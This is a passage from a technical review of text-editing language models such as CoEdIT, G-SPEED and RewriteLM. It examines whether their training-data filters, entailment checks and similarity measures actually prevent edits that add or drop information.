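| G-SPEED, more neutral | "benefits that no other single technology brings" | "features which it claims that no other single technology brings" | The writer's own claim becomes someone else's |

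Some of these edits are reasonable. A person who asks for neutral wording may well want "exposé" removed, and Raheja and colleagues allowed small changes of meaning in style edits. "Some writers" is less faithful to the original claim but more likely to be true. A Wikipedia editor said the change to "about one hour" improved readability, and it did. But a model that learned to round like this would raise a dose of 53 milligrams by 13%. This pair also got past a filter meant to exclude revisions that only change a time.

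Most of the CoEdIT examples remove information and add none. This contradicts the description of the edits as preserving meaning, but it barely weakens the claim about hallucination, which concerns additions. It weakens the claim about harm more, as the leaflet shows.

G-SPEED's simplification example loses much more. The source paragraph says that an album's sales slowed in Europe when the record company recalled 150,000 faulty discs. It names six countries and explains that the discs opened with a live recording of a different band. The revision is a single sentence about the recall and omits the slower sales, the countries and the other band. The editor's comment was "rm unnecessary detail", which is probably a fair description for an encyclopedia. But a user who pastes in a complaint to the record company might want to keep some of those details.

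The way the composite pairs were selected may have made such losses more common. For instructions that combine correction, paraphrasing and simplification, Raheja and colleagues looked for revisions that differ a lot from the source, are shorter and less complex, and keep few of its words. Both good simplifications and revisions that drop part of the content fit this description. In the pair about ageing, the revision is 63% as long as the source, and all of the shortening comes from deleting "from physical and mental depreciation". That deletion therefore makes the pair score better on measures meant to find useful examples.

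Other composite pairs do add information. A learner's question, "How about taking account of psychology?", becomes "One such perspective is to take psychology into account." The revision refers back to perspectives that are not in the source. The corrector presumably saw them earlier in the essay, but the model receives only this sentence. The notice on the clinic's door has the same problem, but this pair comes from a corrected learner essay, which should be one of the safest sources of training data.

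The developers chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't show how common such pairs are. Estimating that requires a random sample, and researchers have audited random samples from Newsela and WikiLarge, two of CoEdIT's sources. Still, Zhang and colleagues call their examples representative, and three of the four change the information in the text. Either such changes are common or the teams did not regard them as changes of meaning.

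Later models reuse the same data. For *Spivavtor*, a Ukrainian version of CoEdIT, Saini, Chernodub and colleagues (2024) machine-translated pairs from WikiLarge and WikiAuto. Native speakers checked a random sample of 100 translated instances and found them largely satisfactory. But if a pair drops a fact in English, an accurate translation will drop it in Ukrainian too. Their example of simplification turns a sentence about water being cold at first and then wet into one about water being both cold and wet, which loses the order of events.

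### What people thought of the edited texts

Raheja and colleagues asked language experts to compare the 3-billion-parameter CoEdIT with GPT3-Edit, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on 50 inputs. Three experts judged each pair of outputs without knowing which model had written which. A majority preferred CoEdIT's output for 64% of the inputs and GPT3-Edit's for 10%, called 4% a tie, and found neither output acceptable for 22%.

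This is an impressive result for a model about sixty times smaller, but it doesn't show how often CoEdIT preserves meaning. The experts made a single choice based on fluency, accuracy and meaning together, so an output that reads well but drops a fact could beat a clumsy one that keeps it. It's also unclear whether both outputs failed on 11 of the 50 inputs because of bad grammar, lost meaning or an ignored instruction.

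On instructions that combined several tasks, the advantage almost disappeared. The experts preferred the model trained on CoEdIT-Composite in 38% of cases and GPT3-Edit in 34%. The test used only 30 inputs, so this is a difference of about one input.

The paper prints ten inputs with the outputs of both systems, which show the kinds of mistakes each one makes. GPT3-Edit adds something in at least four of them. Asked to reword a judge's dissent about medicating a prisoner, it introduces "important testimony" that the source does not mention. In another example, it adds that a man named Brian "was a cool guy". It also supplies the first name of Quattrone, a witness. The name is correct but not in the source, so it counts as unfaithful but factual.

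When the CoEdIT models change the meaning of a text, they mostly do it by leaving out information. One source describes a jury's request for transcripts of Quattrone's testimony about his role in allocating shares, and both CoEdIT outputs omit what the testimony was about. In the message about Brian, the composite model mentions his suspension but omits his questions, which the writer had called the coolest.

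This pattern fits the argument. A model trained on pairs that lose information more often than they add it should do the same. However, the two systems also differ in size, design and the rest of their training, and the developers chose which outputs to print. CoEdIT also sometimes adds information. One source text says that fives, a British ball game, is believed to have the same origins as many racquet sports. The composite model rewrote this to say that fives is "believed to have originated from racquet sports". This is a hallucination because the source doesn't say that fives came from racquet sports.

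In the mEdIT paper, Raheja and colleagues asked linguists to rate preservation of meaning separately, on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. This is a much better test of whether the edits preserve meaning. The linguists rated about 10% of the English outputs bad or very bad, compared with 3% in German, 27% in Spanish and 54% in Arabic. The Arabic outputs also got poor ratings for fluency, so some of them may have been too garbled to preserve much meaning. Even the English figure is high for a model whose developers meant to avoid meaning changes. The ratings don't distinguish added meaning from lost meaning, so they don't measure how often the model hallucinates.

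### The missing comparison

To test whether the filter reduces hallucination, a developer would train two copies of the same model on the same number of pairs, one with the filter and one without. People would then count the unsupported statements in both models' edits of the same texts. Testing the claim about harm would require a separate count of harmful outputs, including those made harmful by a deletion.

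None of the three papers reports such an experiment or measures hallucination or harm directly. Raheja and colleagues tested CoEdIT without its fine-tuning, with short task labels in place of instructions, and with instructions shuffled between tasks. For mEdIT, they varied the language of the instructions, the type and size of the model, and the amount of data for each task. Zhang and colleagues removed each of G-SPEED's two training stages in turn and tried different model designs. Removing a whole stage also removes the good pairs along with the bad ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Most of the results are SARI scores or similar measures of overlap with a reference edit, which don't measure faithfulness directly.

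One of CoEdIT's experiments does bear on whether clean pairs are enough. For paraphrasing, the team used a program that compares the overall meaning of two sentences. On a set of news sentences, the scores out of 100 were:

| Model with 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuned on the 82,000 pairs? | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| CoEdIT | Yes, with the right instructions | 99.6 |
| CoEdIT with shuffled instructions | Yes | 92.6 |
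| FLAN-T5 | No | 92.5 |
| T5 with task labels | Yes | 87.4 |

An unedited copy scores 100. CoEdIT comes close to that while rewording the sentences much more than the untrained FLAN-T5 does, which is good evidence that fine-tuning helped. However, three of these models were trained on the same source and target texts and their scores still differ by 12 points, so the starting model and the instructions evidently matter a great deal. Selecting the pairs therefore cannot by itself guarantee that the meaning survives. The score is also a crude measure, since GPT3-Edit gets 98.7 on the same test but readily adds made-up details elsewhere.

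Without the comparison, the claim about hallucination is plausible but untested, and the size of any effect is unknown. The claim about harm has less support because it fails for deletions and for harmful source texts even if the filter works perfectly, and G-SPEED's claim of "no possibility" has no support.

Raheja and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on edits that preserve meaning could make CoEdIT less useful when someone needs facts corrected. For example, a researcher might ask the model to change the accuracy reported in a sentence from 78% to 83%. The new figure comes from the user, so using it would not be a hallucination. But a filter that rejects every change of fact also rejects the examples from which a model could learn to make this edit.

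## What an audit of the Newsela and WikiLarge training pairs found

CoEdIT and DELIteraTeR both use Newsela and WikiLarge as sources of clarity edits. Devaraj and colleagues had people check 1,559 pairs from the two datasets to measure how often simplification changes the information in a text. In most Newsela pairs, the simplified version left out information, and in nearly a third it added some. These changes were much less common in the WikiLarge pairs they checked, though there are reasons to doubt that the same is true of its training pairs.

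### Where the pairs come from

Editors at Newsela, a company that makes reading material for schools, rewrote 1,130 news articles at four reading levels. In *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research*, Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles (2015) used a program to match sentences across the versions by the words they share. But the editors worked on whole articles, so they could move a fact from one sentence to the next. Devaraj and colleagues point out that one sentence pair then seems to lose the fact and another seems to add it, even though the article keeps it.

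Zhang and Lapata (2017) assembled WikiLarge from older collections in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its 296,402 training pairs match sentences from English Wikipedia with simpler ones, mainly from Simple English Wikipedia, which volunteers write for children and people learning English. The volunteers rarely rewrite a regular article from start to finish, so two matched sentences may be about the same subject without meaning the same thing.

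It's unclear how many of these pairs were used to train CoEdIT or DELIteraTeR, because neither team gives a count for each source. CoEdIT's training data has 13,000 clarity pairs from five sources. For DELIteraTeR, Kim and colleagues started with 1.69 million clarity sentences from outside datasets and had 22,000 left after preparing the data, which included their length and similarity filter.

### What the annotators found

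Devaraj and colleagues took their pairs from the parts of each dataset that researchers set aside for validation and testing. They used 400 validation pairs from each dataset, 400 test pairs from Newsela and all 359 from WikiLarge. Three crowd workers, who had first passed a qualification test, judged each pair. They gave separate scores for insertion, deletion and substitution: 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a change that keeps the main idea, and 2 for a change that loses it. A further label marked gibberish. The majority decided, and the results for the test pairs were:

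| Change | Dataset | None or trivial | Minor | Severe | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Newsela | 68.2% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| Insertion | WikiLarge | 91.1% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Deletion | Newsela | 15.8% | 40.8% | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| Deletion | WikiLarge | 76.2% | 18.0% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Substitution | Newsela | 94.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Substitution | WikiLarge | 90.1% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

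In Newsela, 31% of pairs add something, which is close to the 30% in the earlier example about closures. The Newsela additions are more varied than the ones in that example, which put a month after "close", so a model has a less regular habit to learn from them. Still, Devaraj and colleagues noticed that editors often added an attribution such as "experts said" to a sentence that mentions no experts, or added a phrase about time. For example, a sentence about parents who could not afford their son's university classes gained "When he grew up". In WikiLarge, the 0.3% for severe insertions is a single pair.

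Severe deletions often removed the main clause and kept a minor one. In one Newsela pair, a creative director says that nobody knows how expensive something is to make until they know how it is made. The simplified sentence keeps only the detail that the director's company has projects in China and Asia.

A very short deletion can also be severe. One WikiLarge source sentence comes from a licence that lets people add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version". The simplified sentence drops those four words, so it also permits changes to the list in the unmodified version, which the original implicitly forbids.

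The workers reached a majority on at least 95% of pairs for each type of change, but most scores were 0, so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions. The deletion figures are therefore fairly reliable, but the substitution figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

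### Whether a cut-off on edit distance would help

Devaraj and colleagues also measured the edit distance of each pair relative to its length. If they divided by the length of the longer text, the result equals 1 minus the character similarity discussed for the DELIteraTeR filter. The Newsela averages are below, with the standard deviation of the distances after the ± sign.

| Newsela pairs with | Edit distance | Average change in length |
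|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.34 ± 0.31 | +1.5% |
| A minor deletion | 0.46 ± 0.13 | −34.8% |
| A severe deletion | 0.53 ± 0.10 | −49.6% |
| No insertion | 0.41 ± 0.17 | −39.4% |
| A minor insertion | 0.51 ± 0.21 | −19.0% |
| A severe insertion | 0.54 ± 0.04 | −38.3% |

Simplified texts with more severe deletions are further from their sources on average, but the groups overlap a lot. Suppose a developer rejects every pair with a distance above 0.40, and the distances in each group follow a bell curve. The filter would remove about 90% of the pairs with severe deletions, 68% of those with minor ones and 42% of those with none. Only about a quarter of the dataset would remain, and 16% of those pairs would have a severe deletion, compared with 43% before. These numbers are rough, since distances can't be negative and so can't exactly follow a bell curve.

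Severe insertions look easier to catch because their distances cluster around 0.54, with a spread of only 0.04. A cut-off of 0.45 would remove nearly all of them, along with about 40% of the pairs that add nothing. But there are only about 44 severe insertions, and the spread is suspiciously small for pairs that vary so much in length (a standard deviation of 29 percentage points).

Change in length identifies deletions somewhat better than edit distance does, since edited text with no deletion stays about as long as its source. It does not help identify severe insertions, because the edited text is on average 38% shorter than its source in pairs with a severe insertion and 39% shorter in pairs without an insertion. Presumably, editors who added something usually cut something else.

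The edit to the licence changes only 26 of 181 characters, for a distance of 0.14. That is below the average of 0.19 for WikiLarge pairs with no deletion, so a cut-off strict enough to reject it would also reject many harmless pairs. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025) has a more extreme example from a model's output, in which Llama replaced the Spanish "desequilibrado" (unbalanced) with its opposite, "equilibrado" (balanced), which is only three letters shorter. The harmful outputs in this example had high probabilities, so a filter based on the model's confidence would probably have kept them.

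### Which errors the models picked up from the data

Devaraj and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older relative of CoEdIT's FLAN-T5, on each dataset. Workers then scored its outputs in the same way as the human simplifications. Counting minor and severe changes together, the rates were:

| Change | Newsela pairs | T5 trained on Newsela | WikiLarge pairs | T5 trained on WikiLarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
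| Insertion | 31.3% | 16.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Deletion | 83.7% | 70.6% | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| Substitution | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 1.6% |

The model trained on Newsela inserted information about seven times as often as the one trained on WikiLarge, and deleted it four times as often. This is the result to expect if the argument for filtering is right, and it comes closer to testing that argument than anything in the CoEdIT paper.

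This comparison is imperfect, however, because the two models simplified different texts, and the percentages suggest that workers scored only about 120 outputs from each. The software also sampled from the Newsela model's probabilities but searched for the WikiLarge model's most probable output. As the example about closures showed, this alone can change how often a model adds something, so some of the difference between the models may not come from the data.

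Zhang and Lapata's model, Dress, is a counterexample. It was also trained on Newsela, but workers found no insertions in its Newsela outputs, though they marked about 10% as gibberish. Zhang and Lapata first trained Dress to imitate the pairs, then rewarded it for output that was simple, fluent and close in meaning to the source. The reward may have discouraged additions. But Dress made severe substitutions in 15.9% of its Newsela outputs, compared with 0.8% in the data. Devaraj and colleagues conclude that models generally introduce substitutions themselves, in which case cleaner pairs would not remove them. T5 doesn't fit that conclusion well, because its substitution rate was close to the data's on Newsela and lower on WikiLarge.

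### Automatic measures that missed the additions

A developer would have had few good tools for removing the bad pairs automatically. SARI, the metric used for most of the CoEdIT results, correlated only weakly with the errors in model outputs, and for some models a higher score was associated with more errors. BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a language model's numerical representations of them, did much better on deletions. Its rank correlation with severity was −0.75 for deletions, but only −0.40 for insertions and −0.13 for substitutions.

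FactCC and DAE, two programs built to find factual errors in summaries, did worse than BERTScore on insertions. DAE did best of all the measures on substitutions, but its correlation was only 0.28.

Devaraj and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on 1,004 more labelled examples. To get more insertions and substitutions, they also made about 10,000 artificial errors, for instance by deleting a phrase from a sentence and treating the shorter version as the source. The classifiers' F1 scores for severe errors were 52 out of 100 for deletions, 30 for insertions and 10 for substitutions. A filter against hallucination most needs to catch insertions, so 30 is poor.

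### Why the rates may not apply to CoEdIT

The audit covered only the simplest of Newsela's four levels, where the average sentence has 12 words, compared with 23 in the originals and 19 at the first level. Milder rewrites probably lose less of the original. Xu and colleagues reproduce an article reporting that only a third of fourth-graders read well. The versions for grades 7 and 6 keep the figure, while those for grades 4 and 3 replace it with "few".

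For WikiLarge, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Zhang and Lapata report that paid workers wrote the validation and test simplifications, eight for each sentence. Someone simplifying a single sentence has little reason to add facts from elsewhere. Devaraj and colleagues don't specify which simplifications they used, but they mention filtering badly matched pairs out of the test set, which suggests that at least some came from Simple English Wikipedia. If paid workers wrote the simplifications they audited, the audit is weak evidence about the training pairs.

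An earlier check by Xu and colleagues suggests those pairs are much worse. They examined 200 random pairs from a Wikipedia collection that later became part of WikiLarge. In 17%, the two sentences had different meanings or only partly overlapped. One pair matches a sentence about the xylophone with one about how high the soprano ranges sound. In another 33%, the two sentences had the same meaning but the second was no simpler. The 0.3% rate of severe insertions is therefore a poor guide to what a model trained on WikiLarge learns.

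CoEdIT's developers also sampled their pairs using measures such as length and word retention, which could have raised or lowered the error rates. As a rough estimate, if all 13,000 clarity pairs were like the audited Newsela pairs, about 4,100 would add information. That is 5% of the training set, but nearly a third of the examples for requests to simplify or clarify a text. Because the instruction is part of the input, a model could learn to add information mainly when someone asks for simpler wording.

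### When leaving something out is the right edit

Simplification is supposed to remove information. Zhang and Lapata list deletion among the most common ways to simplify a sentence, and Devaraj and colleagues acknowledge that some simplification systems may accept changes they call errors. This is a good defence of most minor deletions, which by definition keep the main idea. It is a much weaker defence of the change to the licence, because someone who relies on the simpler version could break the licence's terms.

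*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) does not classify removing an unimportant fact or adding a useful explanation as an error. But whether a fact is important depends on the reader. Someone learning English may not need a technical detail that is crucial to someone trying to understand the science. A filter that compares only the source and the revision can't determine which reader the editor had in mind.

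Even by this more forgiving standard, newer systems made many mistakes. Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of simplified sentences from scientific abstracts, produced by systems based on large language models for a 2024 competition. Annotators found at least one error in 69% of cases. That figure includes bad punctuation and random strings of words, which are probably much rarer in current models. About 20% lost important information, and 16% contained material outside the task, such as an opinion or extra facts. Another category, "faithfulness hallucinations", applied to 14% and covers only simplifications that contradicted the source, not additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

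These rates are also uncertain. When five annotators labelled the same 104 sentences, their agreement on errors of information, which include the contradictions, was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.02). Their agreement on errors of simplification, such as lost content, was higher (kappa = 0.26).

The automatic detectors did little better than before. Vendeville and colleagues measured how well each one ranked faulty simplifications above correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FactCC got 0.68 and BERTScore got 0.23. But BERTScore measures similarity, so low values should indicate errors, and reversing it gives 0.77, better than FactCC. Vendeville and colleagues instead took the 0.23 as a sign of limited ability. Even when reversed, BERTScore only indicates that something is wrong with a sentence. On contradictions, the best average precision of any detector was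 0.17, when guessing would give about 0.14.

General-purpose models still add information when asked not to. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), researchers had four language models restate citizens' contributions to public consultations more clearly, and annotators corrected the results. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen never wrote. Models did this even when specifically told to add nothing. The figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how many restatements contained errors.

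## How RewriteLM filters edits with an entailment model

RewriteLM is a family of models from Google Research that rewrite passages of several sentences on request, for example to make them more formal or more detailed. The RewriteLM team used an entailment model to check individual training pairs, whereas CoEdIT's developers chose whole datasets that seemed safe. The RewriteLM team also rewarded the model for rewrites that passed a similar check. In principle, an entailment check catches an added date or a missing "not", which a length filter lets through. However, the team also used entailment scores to measure the results, and those scores can be high for texts that very probably add information.

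### What the filter removes

In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) took most of their training pairs from Wikipedia's revision history. They dropped revisions whose comments mention reverts or vandalism, revisions that only change formatting, and source texts of one or two sentences. Editors' comments often make poor instructions, so the team trained a model to write better ones from the pairs. For more variety, they had a language model write an instruction for a text and another model carry it out.

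In the published version, by Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024), the training set has 24,384 pairs, of which 18,196 come from Wikipedia and 6,188 were written by models. On average, the Wikipedia revisions are slightly shorter than their sources (98 words against 112). The model-written revisions are nearly twice as long as their sources (267 words against 139), even though they are supposed to add no information.

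The filter works as follows:

1. An entailment model checks each pair in both directions.
2. If the revision contains an unsupported addition that a simple rule can remove, the program deletes the addition and keeps the pair.
3. The program discards every other pair that fails, including those whose revision lost information.
4. It also discards pairs whose two texts barely differ.

Deleting the addition saves useful pairs. For example, cutting "in March" from the revised clinic sentence leaves a good sentence. But Shu and colleagues don't list their rules, so it is hard to know how often deletion works this well.

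This filter checks for lost information, so it is stricter than IteraTeR's labels or CoEdIT's choice of datasets, both of which mostly allow deletions. It should reject the leaflet that no longer mentions kidney disease. It should also reject most summaries, even though Shu and colleagues give "Summarize the text" as an example instruction.

The last step also has a drawback. Shu and colleagues wanted a model that makes substantial changes, so they discarded pairs in which an editor only fixed one typo. Such pairs are among the least likely to change the meaning, and they teach a model not to over-edit. Shu and colleagues don't report how many pairs each step removed or what entailment score a training pair needed.

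### How the checks became a reward

After fine-tuning, Shu and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a reward model, which learns from examples of better and worse outputs. People often supply these comparisons, but the team also generated some automatically with a rule based on the filter. In the 2024 version, a rewrite t of a source x scores 1 if it meets every condition that applies, and 0 otherwise:

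| Condition | Applies to |
|---|---|
| EditRatio(x, t) ≥ 1.2 | Every request |
| NLI(x, t) ≥ 0.7 | Every request |
| NLI(t, x) ≥ 0.7 | Every request |
| LenRatio(x, t) ≤ 0.6 | Requests to shorten |
| LenRatio(x, t) ≥ 2 | Requests to elaborate |

The two NLI scores are the entailment scores in each direction. The edit ratio is the word-level edit distance divided by the length of the source. A program uses keywords to recognise requests to shorten or elaborate.

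Shu and colleagues use a text about children's diets to illustrate the task. The source gives examples of foods from the dairy, vegetable, grain, meat, and fat and sugars groups. The instruction is to write an easier version, and the rewrite lists the five groups as "dairy, vegetables, grains, meat and beans, and fruits". The source does not entail the rewrite, because the rewrite adds beans and fruits. The rewrite also omits the fat and sugars group, so it doesn't entail the source either. An accurate entailment model would give this pair a low score in both directions.

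The pair also fails on edit ratio. The source has 111 words and the rewrite has 95. The edit distance between two texts is never more than the word count of the longer one, because one can replace words one by one and then add or delete the rest. The distance here is at most 111, so the ratio is at most 1, below the required 1.2.

The same argument applies to any rewrite that is no longer than its source. A shortened text can't score 1, because it must be at most 0.6 times as long as the source and also have an edit ratio that only a longer text can reach. The team discards any request whose outputs all score 0. Taken literally, the rule therefore provides no examples of good shortening, and for other requests the preferred output is always longer than its source.

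Asked to elaborate on "Our shop sells bread, cheese and milk," a model might return "Our shop sells bread. Our shop also sells cheese. Our shop sells milk as well." The length ratio is 15/7 (about 2.14) and the edit ratio is 9/7 (about 1.29). Each text entails the other, so this tedious rewrite scores 1. A more useful rewrite that mentioned where the cheese comes from would fail, because the source doesn't contain that information. For elaborations, the rule can only reward padding, statements of what the source already implies, or additions that the entailment model fails to detect.

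When some outputs for a request score 1 and others score 0, the team picks one of each, which are called t₊ and t₋ here. The reward model r learns from the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, t₊) − r(x, t₋))

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the reward model scores the good output further above the bad one.

### What the benchmark measured

Shu and colleagues tested the models on OpenRewriteEval, their collection of 1,629 instructions and source texts with rewrites by people. The versions based on PaLM 2, a Google language model, had these average scores:

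| Model | Length ratio | Edit ratio | Source entails output | Output entails source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 without fine-tuning | 5.87 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 trained on Alpaca's general instructions | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| RewriteLM, fine-tuned | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| RewriteLM, reinforcement learning without the rule | 1.72 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| RewriteLM, reinforcement learning with the rule | 1.91 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

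The edit ratios can't have been calculated the way Shu and colleagues describe. If outputs are on average 1.91 times as long as their sources, the added words alone would make the average edit ratio at least 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.29. The ratios may still be useful for comparing models, since the team presumably calculated them all the same way.

None of these comparisons isolates the filter's effect. The first model hasn't been trained to follow instructions and writes nearly six times as much text as it was given, so almost any fine-tuning would improve its scores. The Alpaca version was trained on different instructions and texts. RewriteLM reports no results for PaLM 2 fine-tuned on the same pairs without the filter.

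The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of the scoring rule, because the models differ only in whether the reward model also learned from the automatic comparisons. Those comparisons raised entailment of the source from 0.81 to 0.87, which suggests that the outputs kept more of the original content, but part of the gain may come from the outputs being longer. When asked to paraphrase, the model trained without the rule returned texts about as long as the source, while the one trained with it returned texts 1.37 times as long. On requests to shorten, outputs went from 0.69 to 0.94 times the source's length, so the model trained with the rule barely shortened the text. Longer outputs are what one would expect if the team really used the threshold of 1.2, which might look like a misprint.

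The results from human raters are less favourable. Raters scored factuality from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the rewrite added nothing important to the reference text. According to Shu and colleagues, the Alpaca version got the highest factuality ratings and the fine-tuned RewriteLM the lowest, although RewriteLM's rewrites scored higher than Alpaca's on entailment by the source (0.93 against 0.90). A higher entailment score therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will find fewer additions. RewriteLM also made larger changes, which gave it more chances to add something, so its low ratings don't show that the filter failed.

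### Long elaborations with high entailment scores

Most of RewriteLM's advantage over the Alpaca version in that score comes from 102 requests to elaborate, which make up 6% of the benchmark. The score is also least believable on these requests.

| Who wrote the elaboration | Length ratio | Source entails elaboration | Elaboration entails source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
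| Alpaca version of PaLM 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| RewriteLM, fine-tuned | 3.84 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| RewriteLM, reinforcement learning with the rule | 4.22 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Typical elaboration requests are "Add more details about fighting styles" and "Elaborate on advantages of JavaScript." The guidelines told the human writers to add relevant information and ideas without making up facts. Their elaborations average 378 words, while the source texts average 211. If the elaborations' score of 0.92 is right, the source texts already implied nearly everything in the extra 167 words. Human-written formal rewrites score lower, at 0.87, although they are only 1.12 times as long as their sources.

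The scores come from an entailment model that Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) developed for *TRUE*, a study of methods for checking factual consistency. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on a dataset of entailment examples. The model takes the whole source and the whole rewrite, and returns a single probability that the source entails the rewrite. By definition, a source does not entail a rewrite that contains even one unsupported sentence, but Honovich and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may miss an error when most of the text is consistent.

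*TRUE* also tested the entailment model on much shorter texts. Across its 11 datasets, the texts to be checked average between 8 and 63 words, and the longest has 133 words. The average human elaboration is nearly three times as long as that. The input limit is unlikely to be the problem, because RewriteLM's inputs and outputs have a maximum of 1,024 tokens each and the entailment model accepts 2,048, so nearly all of both texts should have fit.

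The score does detect some added content. PaLM 2 without fine-tuning wrote elaborations 5.85 times as long as their sources, and these scored only 0.72. But the Alpaca version's elaborations were shorter than their sources and scored even lower, while RewriteLM's were about four times as long and scored 0.93 or more. A likely explanation is that RewriteLM repeated much of the source before adding to it, which made the whole output seem supported. The Alpaca version may have returned little besides the new details. This would fit the last column, where the RewriteLM trained with reinforcement learning scores much higher than the Alpaca version.

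Some of the human elaborations may add no new information, because people can lengthen a text by spelling out what it implies. The lower score for formal rewrites may also reflect real changes in meaning. The guidelines let writers start with a formal text and create the informal source from it, for instance by changing "It is believed that" to "I think that". In the resulting pair, the formal rewrite turns one person's opinion into a common belief, which the source doesn't entail.

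Checking a sample of the elaborations sentence by sentence would show how much each explanation contributes. Without that check, the score of 0.92 is poor evidence that people added almost nothing, and a score of 0.99 for a text more than four times as long as its source is even weaker evidence.

### Which errors entailment models make

The entailment model does reasonably well on short texts. Honovich and colleagues measured how well it ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, and it averaged 81.5 out of 100 over nine datasets. Guessing would score 50, and simple word overlap scored 63.8.

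The model also handles changes in word order fairly well. In one dataset, for example, a sentence in which Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums is paired with one in which they swap roles. The model's ranking score on this dataset was 86.4. With a cut-off tuned on separate examples, it classified about 82% of the pairs correctly, so a filter would still misclassify nearly one in five such pairs.

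Subtle errors are harder to detect. For example, one source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the generated text calls it "actually a french word". The entailment model and the other two best methods all missed this error. All three also did worse when the source had more than 200 tokens. The entailment model still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens, but long rewrites are largely untested.

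Developers now have better entailment models. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) reports higher average scores on the *TRUE* benchmark for models trained on a large set of generated examples. A filter that used one of these models would probably catch more meaning-changing edits than RewriteLM's did, but entailment models still have problems with meaning-preserving changes in more recent tests.

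In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) reworded summaries in ways meant to preserve their facts, then measured how much six automatic scores changed. One kind of rewording used a logically equivalent negation, such as "the drug is not unsafe" for "the drug is safe". Two scores based on entailment changed moderately for these negations and for shortened summaries, especially on stories and legal judgments. UniEval, which uses a question-answering model, performed badly on the negations in all three datasets. GPT-4o wrote the altered summaries and people didn't check them, so some may have changed the facts. Still, a filter with this weakness would discard good rewrites, and more often for some kinds of wording than others.

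Leading entailment models can also change their decisions when someone rewords a sentence slightly without changing its meaning, as experiments in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) showed.

A filter can also perform well on its developer's own examples and fail on other people's. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested an entailment model on instructions that had been either faithfully reworded or changed in meaning. Its ranking score was 0.83 out of 1 on one set, but 0.53, barely better than guessing, on a second set written separately. The second set had only 40 pairs, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. This is weak evidence about entailment models in general, but it is a good reason to test a filter on text from several sources.

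### Why embedding similarity is a poor substitute

Another way to compare two texts, which takes less compute, is to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its content, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. A developer might keep every edit pair whose similarity is above some cut-off.

Frias examined a check of this kind in a working system of AI agents. It was meant to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction's similarity to the original fell below 0.60, which was taken as a sign that the meaning had changed. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them because the similarity was never lower than 0.83. In one, the instruction for patients with chest tightness changed from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and the similarity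 was still 0.96.

A stricter cut-off would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites often had lower similarities than harmful ones. Changes to numbers and units were among the worst cases. Their ranking score on the separately written examples was 0.07, meaning that in about 93% of comparisons the faithful rewrite was rated less similar to the original than the edit that changed a quantity. Changes from "must" to "should" scored almost as low. Negation scored 0.44, which is nearer to chance.

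The cause is much the same as with DELIteraTeR's character measure. A reversal often changes fewer words than a faithful rewrite. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well, with scores from 0.79 to 0.90. But real edits aren't matched this way, and replacing the system's embedding model with one of the strongest still gave a score of 0.43 on the separately written examples. The tests were small and used instructions from one project, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary prose.

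Other work has found the same problem with negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of similarity in this field is mainly about topic and leaves out negation. A sentence and its opposite are similar by that definition, but an editing model trained on such pairs could learn to reverse what a writer meant.

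### When the filter also grades the results

Shu and colleagues used entailment to select training pairs, build the reward and evaluate the finished model, and they describe only one entailment model. If it consistently fails to detect some kind of addition, such additions can enter the training data, appear in the finished model's output and go unnoticed in the evaluation.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training pairs contain an unsupported addition, and that the entailment model detects 200 of them but always misses the other 100 because they follow a long stretch of copied text. The filter leaves 800 pairs, of which 100 (12.5%) still contain an addition. If a model trained on either the original or the filtered set makes each kind of addition as often as it appears in the training pairs, filtering reduces the true rate of additions from 30% to 12.5%. An evaluation with the same entailment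 model would report a fall from 20% to zero, because it would miss the same kind of addition in the trained model's output.

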